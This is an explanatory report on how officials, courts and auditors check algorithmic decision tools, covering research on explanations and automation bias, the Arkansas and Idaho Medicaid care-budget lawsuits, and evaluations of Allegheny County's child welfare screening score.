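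The same explanation can affect people differently depending on their experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When the AI was wrong, written explanations led people without AI experience to switch to its suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with AI experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than written ones did, 59.0% of the time. A developer who tests an explanation on colleagues may therefore learn little about how it will affect a caseworker.

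Effort also affects whether people catch an AI's mistakes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. In those studies, explanations reduced excessive reliance when they were easy to understand, and people used the explanations more when they could earn more by performing well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A screen that puts the original record one click away from each input might help a busy caseworker more than a longer explanation.

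### Explanations that hide bias

Overseers often have to judge a whole system rather than a single answer, and even an accurate explanation of a system can mislead them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to put it into use. Some students saw the model itself, and the others each saw one of three explanations of it.

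Only 9.1% of participants who saw the model itself trusted it, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and cited past jail terms and missed court dates instead. That explanation was accurate in that it matched the model's output for 98.2% of defendants, because other facts in the records were closely enough related to race and gender to stand in for them. When the explanation included race and gender, only 10% trusted the model. Each version had only about ten readers, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

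The students in that experiment read explanations that the researchers had designed to deceive them. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, got a similar effect by adding correct information that was irrelevant to fairness. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

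The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a line on where the model came from. Another group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features and short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. The charts suggested that the model considered grades, although it used only race and gender.

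People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When they got a candidate wrong, their answer matched the model's 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people wrote that something was wrong with how the model treated race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Most of that group still missed the problem. Participants saw eight cases and nobody counted the predictions by race, which was not enough for anyone in any group to describe correctly what the model was doing.

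An explanation that lists race or gender among a model's inputs helps people notice that the model uses them, but it doesn't help when the model relies on a proxy variable. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, 2023) reports experiments in which people who saw explanations detected direct bias but missed indirect bias. The explanations also tended to make people agree more with the biased predictions, whether the bias was direct or indirect. Telling participants that the model was biased, or that an input was linked to the protected characteristic, helped them detect bias through proxies. Someone has to analyse the data beforehand to provide that information.

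*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) had a more hopeful result. In the experiment, 48 Americans without legal expertise granted or denied parole in invented cases built from real criminal records. Each participant worked alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's racial bias, in varying order. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart added. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

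The study is weak evidence that the chart helped. Participants judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and luck produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. An even-handed person who gets 60% of cases right would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in these conditions, which is close to the pattern in the results. The researchers had run a simulation beforehand and concluded that the difference in numbers would not matter. The charts also came from a random number generator rather than a model, so participants had no real bias to catch. A fairer test would give the same number of cases in every condition and use a model with a known bias.

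### Would trained officials do better?

Most of these participants were paid volunteers recruited online, who had nothing to lose from a wrong answer. Officials know their field and are accountable for their decisions, so they might check more carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this some support. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none.

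*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task in which an AI sometimes gave wrong advice. On easy items, the cadets followed the wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts doing real tasks from their jobs performed better with an explainable AI than with one that gave no reasons.

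These results carry over only partly to public offices. Scoring a family or a benefit claim means predicting something that has not happened yet or that nobody has checked, so staff often cannot tell the right answer by looking at the case. According to the 2025 survey, most of the studies that found automation bias used prediction tasks, whose difficulty may itself push people towards the machine's answer. Councillors and school board members also resemble the volunteers more than the experts, because they rarely use the system and have no practice at the task.

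*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2022) compared people making government decisions without an algorithm, with support from hand-written business rules, and with support from machine learning. Explanations combined with experience helped participants detect wrong suggestions, but even experienced participants missed some.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most realistic test, which followed 156 counsellors at work in six job centres of a public employment service in the European Union. Between October 2019 and June 2020, a model rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep or replace the rating. At three of the centres, chosen at random, counsellors also saw a SHAP list of six inputs. The researchers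 later checked who had stayed unemployed.

Counsellors who saw the list of reasons were generally about 4 percentage points less accurate in their final assessments of people whom the model rated as high risk. They were a further 10 points less accurate when the list included a college education. The model treated a degree as a sign of higher risk, but the counsellors believed that it lowered the risk. Most of the further loss came from cases in which they replaced the model's rating. The list drew their attention to a reason that looked wrong, and they too often rejected a correct rating.

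This danger is different from blind trust. An explanation that contradicts common sense may expose a broken model, as the bathroom price should have done, or it may reflect a correct but surprising pattern. The counsellors could not tell which they were seeing. With only three centres in each group, differences between the centres could explain part of the result. The pandemic also began partway through the trial, and the counsellors' belief about degrees might have served them better in ordinary times.

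Wan and colleagues noted that the counsellors received no feedback on the accuracy of their judgments. They recommended showing staff both their own errors and the model's, which an office can do only if it records what happened to the people it assessed.

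## Arkansas and Idaho: courts examine care budget formulas

The job centre counsellors could keep or replace a rating, but they could not require anyone to explain it. Courts can, partly because officials must answer questions there under oath. In Arkansas and Idaho, disabled people sued over formulas that had cut their home care, and judges with no technical training had to decide whether to allow the cuts.

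Both formulas were used in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states fund together. Medicaid pays for nursing homes, and it lets states pay for care at home instead, which usually costs less. Arkansas allotted each person weekly hours of care, and Idaho allotted each person a yearly budget in dollars.

### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

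Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move. His parents provide this care, and Arkansas used to pay for 56 hours of it a week based on a nurse's assessment, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). In 2016 the state reduced care for him and for Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease.

*ARChoices*, a 2017 Legal Aid of Arkansas guide for people on the programme, describes how the method for setting care hours changed. Until 2013, a nurse asked about 30 questions and set the hours. From 2013, the nurse asked more than 280 questions and still set the hours. From 2016, the questions stayed the same, but a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, set the hours.

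The nurse scores how much help a person needs with tasks such as eating or getting on and off the toilet, from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). She also records diagnoses, treatments such as dialysis, and problems such as pressure sores. The software uses these answers to put the person in one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group gets the same fixed number of weekly hours. The nurse can no longer add hours for someone whose situation the questions miss.

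One argument for the change was that two nurses might give the same person different hours, and a state spokesperson called the new assessment "much more objective", *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* reports. Federal Medicaid officials later told the state they would not approve a return to nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*.

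The state's Department of Human Services did not regularly count how many people lost hours. A review in May 2016 found that 47%, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours, but the department produced no figures on the size of the cuts. Most of the hundred or so people who came to Legal Aid had been receiving 40 hours or more and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. People with small cuts had less reason to call a lawyer, so this group was not a random sample.

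### Questions under oath

Legal Aid sued in federal court, and the case went to trial in October 2016 with Jacobs as the plaintiff and her son acting on her behalf. Her lawyers had about four months to prepare and spent much of that time on depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial.

Craig Cloud, who ran the division responsible for the programme, and senior colleagues testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The department also admitted losing the data it had used to set each group's hours.

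Those admissions did not show that anyone's hours were wrong. The director in Los Angeles could not explain his county's model either, but it may still work well. Stronger evidence of error came out at trial, where the state's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client. If both used the same answers, at least one of them had applied the rules incorrectly. According to press reports, the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. Legal Aid's guide mentions the mismatch without giving a cause, and the written judgment does not mention it.

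Recomputing a decision in this way requires the person's answers, the written rules, and someone able to apply them, but not access to the software. The RUGs rules fill 16 pages, so applying them by hand is tedious but possible. Someone who knows the person also has to check the answers. For example, someone who lifts a parent out of bed every morning can tell that a score of "supervision" is wrong. Legal Aid told clients to check their 18-page assessment reports because nurses sometimes recorded answers wrongly or rated people as more capable than they were.

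Recomputing a result can show that the software put someone in the wrong group, but not whether that group's hours of care are enough. Nobody could check how the department had chosen the hours because it had lost its data.

### Two rulings that left the formula unjudged

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on notice, the duty to tell people why the state is cutting their benefits. He ruled against her on "ascertainable standards", the requirement that an agency decide by rules definite enough for people to know what they must prove. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), an order on legal fees, he called the standards claim "the core of the case" and noted that he had required a substantial expansion of the state's notices.

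Marshall gave his reasons aloud at the trial, and the written judgment does not repeat them. One possible reading is that a formula can be a definite standard even if no official understands it, because it gives the same answer whenever someone applies it correctly. Requiring a definite standard protects people against officials who make up rules as they go, but does little to protect them from a precise rule that is wrong.

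In January 2017 seven people on the programme, including Ledgerwood, sued in state court on different grounds. They alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, and argued that the state had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. The judge agreed, and in May 2018 he barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

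This ruling helped far more people than the federal one, but it depended only on whether the state had announced the formula properly, not on how good the formula was. The department later adopted a new rule properly, and the judge lifted the ban. In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal because there was nothing left to decide.

Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the state case, writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the replacement system was technically simpler but found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid sued again. The weekly care hours of a later client, Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, had fallen from 33 to 24. Her suit alleged that the state's notices were still inadequate, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed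 over in-home care cuts*.

### Idaho's trade secret

In Idaho, a court did examine the formula itself. Richard Eppink, legal director of the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes the case in an interview with Stanley (2017), *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. He began hearing from adults with developmental disabilities whose annual budgets had dropped by 20% or 30%. When he asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials said the method was a trade secret.

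Eppink sued in January 2012 in a case that came to cover about 4,000 people. Within a couple of weeks, the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. The US Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without a fair procedure, known as due process, and the courts treat benefits a person is entitled to as property. Medicaid law also requires a notice that gives the reasons for a cut.

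The disclosed formula, described in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's decision in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), was simple arithmetic. An assessor visited each person and ticked boxes on a six-page form. The software started from a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted dollars for each entry. One woman's constant for 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The formula subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

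Anyone with the list of dollar amounts could check this sum on a calculator, but that would have confirmed only the arithmetic, not whether $3,190.68 was a sensible amount to subtract for someone's age. The lawyers hired experts to find out where the dollar amounts had come from.

### The records behind the formula

The state had worked out the amounts from past records of people on the programme. It started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or absurd, including one that gave a person a budget of $24 million. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, and nobody at the time asked why.

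Judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote that 66% of the original records had gone unused, but the figures in the ruling imply that 79% of all 3,512 records went unused. The 66% figure is roughly right only if the total leaves out the first 1,300 records the state discarded.

The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically sound result. That argument depended on the missing records resembling the rest, and they did not. The state's own analyst, Derrick Snow, had found that one region was substantially underrepresented, apparently because its record-keeping had changed. Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and a lack of quality control.

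The state's second defence was that the average person spent less than their budget. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", since hundreds of people could have too little while the average person had enough. The ruling does not mention another flaw in the statistic. People had to keep their plans within their budgets, so average spending would normally fall below the average budget whether or not the budgets were adequate.

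The state's own staff gave more telling evidence. A programme manager estimated that about 15% of people might need more than the formula gave them, and Snow put the figure at up to 10%. The state had previously allowed reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the formula's figure. Before the state abolished it, 62% of reconsidered budgets had increased. People with good reason to complain were probably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so the formula may have been wrong for less than 62% of people overall. Still, a rate that high should have prompted someone to check the other budgets.

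The state did not monitor the formula. It had never counted how many people received too little, and it had not recalculated the formula every year, although it knew that it should. The programme manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

Eppink asked Idaho officials how the assessment answers became a dollar figure. Each named a colleague who would know, until "everybody was pointing around in a circle". Arkansas officials had admitted that nobody in their department could explain the formula. That problem may be harder to notice from inside an agency when, as in Idaho, each official believes that a colleague can explain it.

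Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. The two sides' statisticians disagreed about how to repair it, and he did not choose between them. He based his ruling on evidence of discarded records and missing checks, and on the staff's estimates, none of which required statistical training to understand. He ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly.

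### What people need in order to contest a cut

The disputed notices in Idaho had a copy of the calculation attached, much like a contribution list. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld an order against cutting budgets without adequate notice, objecting that the notices did not explain why people's budgets had gone down. A list of this year's additions and subtractions does not explain a drop, which may come from a changed answer on the form or, as in 2011, from a new formula.

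The state's next form had a box for assessors to tick if they had "observed or verified" a change. Winmill noted that an assessor could tick it after relying entirely on someone else's remark. He suggested adding a separate box for verified changes and a required space to explain how the assessor had verified them. Without that explanation, a person has no way to know what evidence to dispute, such as a sister's statement that they now dress themselves.

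Assessors also scored people in a 20-page booklet, copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at their booklets but could not copy them or use them at appeal hearings. The state imposed these limits because the publisher held the copyright and feared financial loss. Winmill ruled that people could not prove an error in a document they were not allowed to use. He suggested disclosing only the scoring pages, under a court order limiting their use.

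Secrecy became an issue a third time with the state's replacement tool. The state offered to give people all their ratings and the scoring key, but not the manual of instructions for assessors. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the US District Court for the District of Idaho rejected this in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023). Only the manual listed what an assessor should consider when rating, for example, the help someone needs to interact with people in the community. Without it, a person could not show in cross-examination that the assessor had departed from the instructions. The publisher was selling the manual on its website, but it refused to let people on the programme have it and ended its contract. Twenty states and the District of Columbia used the same tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Judge rules against Idaho Medicaid program* (2023).

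Documents are of little use to people who cannot act on them. Almost 39% of people on the Idaho programme had no legal guardian. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for some of them, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could manage an appeal without help. Winmill therefore ordered the state to find each person a competent representative before confirming a cut. The state now trains and pays people to serve as representatives.

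### Years and money

Idaho settled in 2016 and aimed to have a new budget tool within two years. It missed that target and then a court deadline of June 2022. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025), Judge Winmill held the state's health department in contempt, although he said the decision was close and acknowledged the department's serious efforts. He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert, to help the two sides choose a tool. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) describes the department as "back to square one".

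Idaho has limited the harm the delay does to claimants by keeping each person's budget at the highest level they have had since July 2011 until the new tool arrives, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. People who joined later have no older, more generous budget, so the discredited formula may still affect them a great deal.

Eppink put the cost of testing the formula at about $50,000, and doubted that a state agency would spend that much without the threat of a lawsuit. By 2016 the court had ordered Idaho to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in fees, and Arkansas had to pay Legal Aid $83,787 for the Jacobs case. American law lets people who win civil rights cases recover such fees from the state, but their lawyers must work for years without knowing whether they will be paid.

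Both cases therefore depended on non-profit lawyers who heard from enough people to notice a pattern. The same is true of a newer suit in Nebraska, where Legal Aid of Nebraska and three other non-profits represent Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities. They argue that the state's assessment system uses an algorithm to cut home care, according to the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*. Bessey wants the court to bar the state from using the system until the system meets legal standards.

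### Models with hundreds of inputs

The number of inputs is not the main obstacle to using these methods on a statistical model. Arkansas asked more than 280 questions, almost as many as the 292 inputs of the Los Angeles child welfare model. The Los Angeles and Allegheny models are both based on weighted sums, so anyone with the weights and a family's record could recompute that family's score in a spreadsheet. Recomputing scores in Allegheny would have exposed the incorrect zeros. Even if a model's steps are unreadable, an expert can correct the inputs and rerun the software.

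It is harder to prove that a correctly computed score is wrong. Legal Aid told clients to log the extra care their relatives provided and what went undone, and a judge can compare such a log with the hours the state allowed. A parent whose family scores 18 for foster care risk has no comparable evidence, because one family's good outcome does not show that its high-risk score was wrong.

The other line of inquiry in the Idaho case applies to any model built from past records, however complicated. A judge, auditor or councillor can ask how many records the developers started with, how many they used, why they dropped the rest, and who has checked the results since. In Idaho, the developers used 733 of 3,512 records and nobody had checked the results since. A person can tell that something is wrong from those answers without understanding the formula.

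## Allegheny County: official evaluations and outside audits

Allegheny County was far more open about its child welfare score than Idaho was about its budget formula, which the state kept secret until a judge ordered its disclosure. The county published the developers' description of the model, paid for an ethical review and two evaluations, and gave its records to outside researchers, including critics. About a third of the $1,185,424 spent developing the tool went to the evaluations, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Yet the software sometimes displayed wrong scores for more than two years, and none of the published reviews and evaluations revealed the fault.

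### The documentation and the ethical review

In spring 2017, about eight months after the launch, the county published the developers' account of how they had built the model. It has since updated this account. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the model and lists every input.

The developers also compared the scores with hospital records, which the model did not use. Among children with the highest placement score, 0.65% had been in hospital for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest. This comparison is good evidence that high scores indicated real danger, but it tested the model as designed, not the scores that the live software displayed.

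The county's documentation overstated the model's accuracy because of how the developers had split their data for testing, and nobody could have found the mistake by reading it. In 2018 Alexandra Chouldechova and three co-authors, including Vaithianathan, gave the details, and the county published a corrected "area under the curve" of 70%. It added that the newer version was "better than digital mammography in asymptomatic women". This comparison may reassure readers without showing how many families the tool flags wrongly.

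Before the launch, the county asked two outside academics, Eileen Gambrill from Berkeley and Tim Dare from Auckland, whether the planned tool would be ethical. They reasoned that hotline staff have to decide about every call and that any method will make mistakes, so the fair test was whether the tool would make fewer than the alternatives. They believed that predictive models were more accurate than professional judgement or checklists, and that their error rates were easier to measure. They concluded that the tool was "ethically appropriate", subject to their recommendations, and that not using the most accurate method would itself raise ethical problems.

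Dare and Gambrill took the racial disparities in the county's records seriously. They wrote that in policing, past stops of young Black men can lead a model to recommend more stops. They thought child welfare was different because a high score leads to a visit, where a professional can find that the family is not at risk, and because the visit is meant to help. That argument is weaker for parents who see an investigation as a threat because they could lose their children.

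Dare and Gambrill relied on two papers by the developers, collected no data of their own, and warned that their assessment depended on having understood the tool correctly. They made their approval conditional on training, continued monitoring, effective services and enough money. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed, and promised weekly support reports and to re-examine the model within a year. Because the software was not yet running, the ethicists could not have found a fault in it, though the monitoring they called for could have done so later.

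### Two evaluations of the tool in use

The consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates evaluated how well the county had introduced the tool. It interviewed managers, caseworkers and outside groups, surveyed hotline workers in September 2016 and February 2017, and reported in January 2018. By the second survey, all respondents felt adequately prepared to use the tool. But only half were confident it could assess risk, and the share who expected it to make their work worse had risen from 6% to 11%.

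This evaluation came closest to finding the fault, because workers reported scores that seemed inaccurate in its surveys. But the consultants used only interviews, surveys and summary statistics, so they did not check these reports against families' files. They recommended that the county keep resolving technical problems and "increase user buy-in". Increasing buy-in makes sense if workers' doubts are mistaken, but many of the scores were wrong.

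In the larger evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) of Stanford University examined whether the tool had improved decisions. They compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator opened a case or somebody reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

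After the launch, decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate, though part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children. Decisions to close a report became slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six. The 11 hotline workers with enough calls to compare became no more consistent with one another, but the group was so small that only a very large change would have been detectable.

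In its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the county's Department of Human Services concluded that there was "no evidence of unintended adverse effects". The county attributed the results for children aged four to six to another change made at the launch. Staff had previously been required to visit the home of any reported child under seven before deciding whether to investigate, and the county had lowered that age to four. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the study could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the new rules. Dare and Gambrill had pointed to evidence that these required visits reduced racial disparities.

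The evaluation's entire "after" period fell within the time when the tool was displaying wrong scores, so Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had measured the effects of a faulty tool. The fault did not stand out because nobody had written down how much improvement a working tool should bring. A small gain that fades could mean the software is broken, the novelty has worn off, or the model was never very useful.

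County staff disclosed more about their own mistakes in the 2019 *Frequently-Asked Questions*, where they admitted that their original checks had not been enough to monitor the tool properly. Some inputs relied on tables that were filled only after the screening call. This may well have produced the wrong zeros, since a search of a table with no entry yet would find nothing. Changes in how the county classified mental health diagnoses had also made some inputs much more or less common than in the data used to build the model, and analysts had to spot this by hand.

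In late 2017, short-staffed hotline workers began sorting reports by apparent seriousness before scoring them. Some reports in the least serious pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. The county had no monitoring that would have caught this, and frontline managers had not reported it. "We were lucky to catch the issue at all," the county wrote. It then began to track how long each report waited for a score and a decision. This is a simple form of outcome monitoring, and a council could read the results without help.

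### The auditor general's visit

Eugene DePasquale, then Pennsylvania's elected auditor general, praised the tool after a visit in October 2017. The fault was present at the time. The tool launched in August 2016 and the county says the fault lasted more than two years, so it ended after August 2018. It must have begun before the visit, because more than three quarters of the hotline reports that researchers checked from August 2016 to December 2017 had displayed a wrong score, far too many to have come from the last two or three months alone.

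The dates don't show that DePasquale saw a wrong score, or that anyone in the county yet knew about the problem. Of the four official documents, only the developers' account and the ethical review were public by then, and neither was based on tests of the software in use. His praise is evidence that the project made a good impression. To learn more, his office would have had to audit it, for example by having the scores of 50 recent reports recalculated.

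### The Carnegie Mellon study

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, used the county's data to study race and overrides in 2022. They compared the decisions that staff had made with the tool's help against an imaginary rule under which staff investigated every child with a high score. Just before the study appeared, the county objected that the researchers had used the wrong dataset and sent them a new one. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reported the results both ways:

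| | Original data | County's new data |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Following the score alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Staff with the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Following the score alone: accurate decisions | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Staff with the tool: accurate decisions | 46.5% | 50.4% |

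The racial result hardly changed. In the new data, following the score alone would have produced a gap of about 18 percentage points between Black and white children, while the actual gap was about 7 points. The scores would also have marked 32.5% of Black children for "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children.

However, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the new data. The researchers withdrew their earlier conclusion and wrote that they could not tell which was more accurate, even when judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. The result reversed mainly because the two datasets included different reports, so anyone who hears that a tool is more accurate than its users should ask which cases the comparison left out.

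Cheng and colleagues also found that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to the Associated Press story that the Pulitzer Center also published. The files used in the rerun contained scores recalculated with the fault corrected, and the original study also seems to have used recalculated scores. Some of the apparent disagreements may therefore have been with scores the workers never saw.

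Erin Dalton, the director of the county's Department of Human Services, did not dispute the figures but called the comparison "hypothetical" because the county would never let the tool decide alone. This is a fair objection to some readings of the study. In the new data, the gap between Black and white children was 7.8 points before the launch and 7.1 afterwards. The finding that workers "reduced" the tool's disparity therefore means that the gap stayed close to its earlier level under their decisions, and would have been larger if they had followed the tool alone.

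But the hypothetical rule matters if the county wants staff to follow the scores more closely, because the real gap would then probably move closer to the one that Cheng and colleagues calculated. In 2019 the county wrote that its default settings had achieved "only minimal additional concurrence with the model". It was considering a stronger approach for the highest and lowest scores, and whether to show scores to the managers of investigations.

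### Design choices as policy choices

Researchers at the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that analyses evidence of rights violations, argued in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) that many decisions that look technical are really policy decisions, which the public ought to debate. The county had given them the weights of several versions of the model, the records used to build it and three months of recent scores.

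One such decision was to give the whole household a single label, based on its highest-scoring child. The researchers describe an invented family in which children aged 5, 10 and 15 score 5, 10 and 18, and the report concerns only the five-year-old. Under the county's rules, the screen would show "High-Risk Protocol", and staff would investigate unless a supervisor overrode it. The county could instead have shown all three scores, or only the five-year-old's.

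Taking the highest score also makes high scores more common. By design, about 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, at least one child would score that high in about 39% of families with three children (1 − 0.85³) and about 56% of families with five. Siblings share much of their family history, so the true figures are lower, but larger families still have more chances to be flagged.

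The ACLU's researchers measured the effect on the county's test data. When they looked at each child's score separately, they found similar shares of Black and other families across most of the scale. The household rule labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size did not fully explain the difference, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

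The rule has a reasonable justification, since county policy already required staff to consider every child in the home, and a sibling who was not the subject of the call may be the one in most danger. A council could weigh that benefit against the 13-point gap without technical training. But the developers generally reported the model's performance for individual children, while hotline staff saw one result per family, so the published figures did not measure the tool's accuracy as staff used it.

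A second choice was to include inputs that a family can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. The jail input applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others. When the researchers rebuilt the model without these "ever-in" inputs, its area under the curve fell from 0.739 to 0.737. This means the inputs helped the model correctly rank about two more of every 1,000 pairs of a child who later entered care and one who did not.

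That is a very small benefit for a permanent mark against a parent, but removing the inputs left most of the disparity in place. In referrals with five or more people, the gap between Black and other households in recommended investigations fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 points. The remaining gap came from the other inputs or the circumstances they reflect. The area under the curve is an average over the whole scale, so a small change in it does not prove that the two models flag the same families.

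The third choice was where to set thresholds. The developers called the threshold they had used to select inputs "rather arbitrary" and based on trial and error in a footnote to their 2017 report. The county has also changed the thresholds that determine what staff see. In 2019 the "Low-Risk Protocol", which closes a report by default, applied to families who scored below 11 and whose children were all at least 12. By 2024 it applied to families who scored up to 12 and whose children were all at least seven. A family with a score of 12 and children aged 8 and 10 would have had no default in 2019 but a default of no investigation in 2024, even if the model had stayed the same.

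Outside auditors can make mistakes too. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists race among the tool's inputs, but according to the county's documents, the developers left it out because it did not improve accuracy. The researchers twice asked the county to comment on the audit before publication, but it did not.

### Disability and the Justice Department

The audit also examined the tool's use of health records. The version studied had three inputs based on public mental health and addiction services, including whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used them. Parents who pay for private treatment leave no such record. The researchers compared people in the county's data whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used the services, which is effectively a what-if test on real records. Those with a history of use scored up to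 three points higher. Three points can move a family from 15, where staff have full discretion, to 18, where investigation is the default.

Ho and Burke (2023) reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* that civil rights lawyers at the US Department of Justice were examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Several people had filed complaints in autumn 2022. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, filed one for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

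The county answered that the disability data helped predict removals, and that parents with disabilities might also need additional support. It had sometimes dropped such data when it updated the model. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, told the ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computer, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*). Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected that such inputs measure what people are and not what they do. The two sides disagree about whether predictive power is enough to justify using a fact about someone, and better statistics would not settle that disagreement.

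Frank told the ABA Journal that the Justice Department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and it is unclear whether it reached any finding.

Frank also said that a caseworker told two of her clients, Andrew and Lauren Hackney, that "the machine" had labelled them high risk. The county says nobody outside the hotline sees the score. The Hackneys could not check the caseworker's claim, because the county did not let families or their lawyers see scores. It had once resisted a judge's demand for one. Dalton worried that parents would avoid services if they knew using them could affect a score. Douglas County, Colorado, by contrast, said it would share scores with families who asked.

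### The county's case for the tool

The county's fullest defence is *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, which its Department of Human Services published in April 2024. It repeats Dare and Gambrill's argument that the tool should be compared with what hotline staff did before. Without a score, staff had investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

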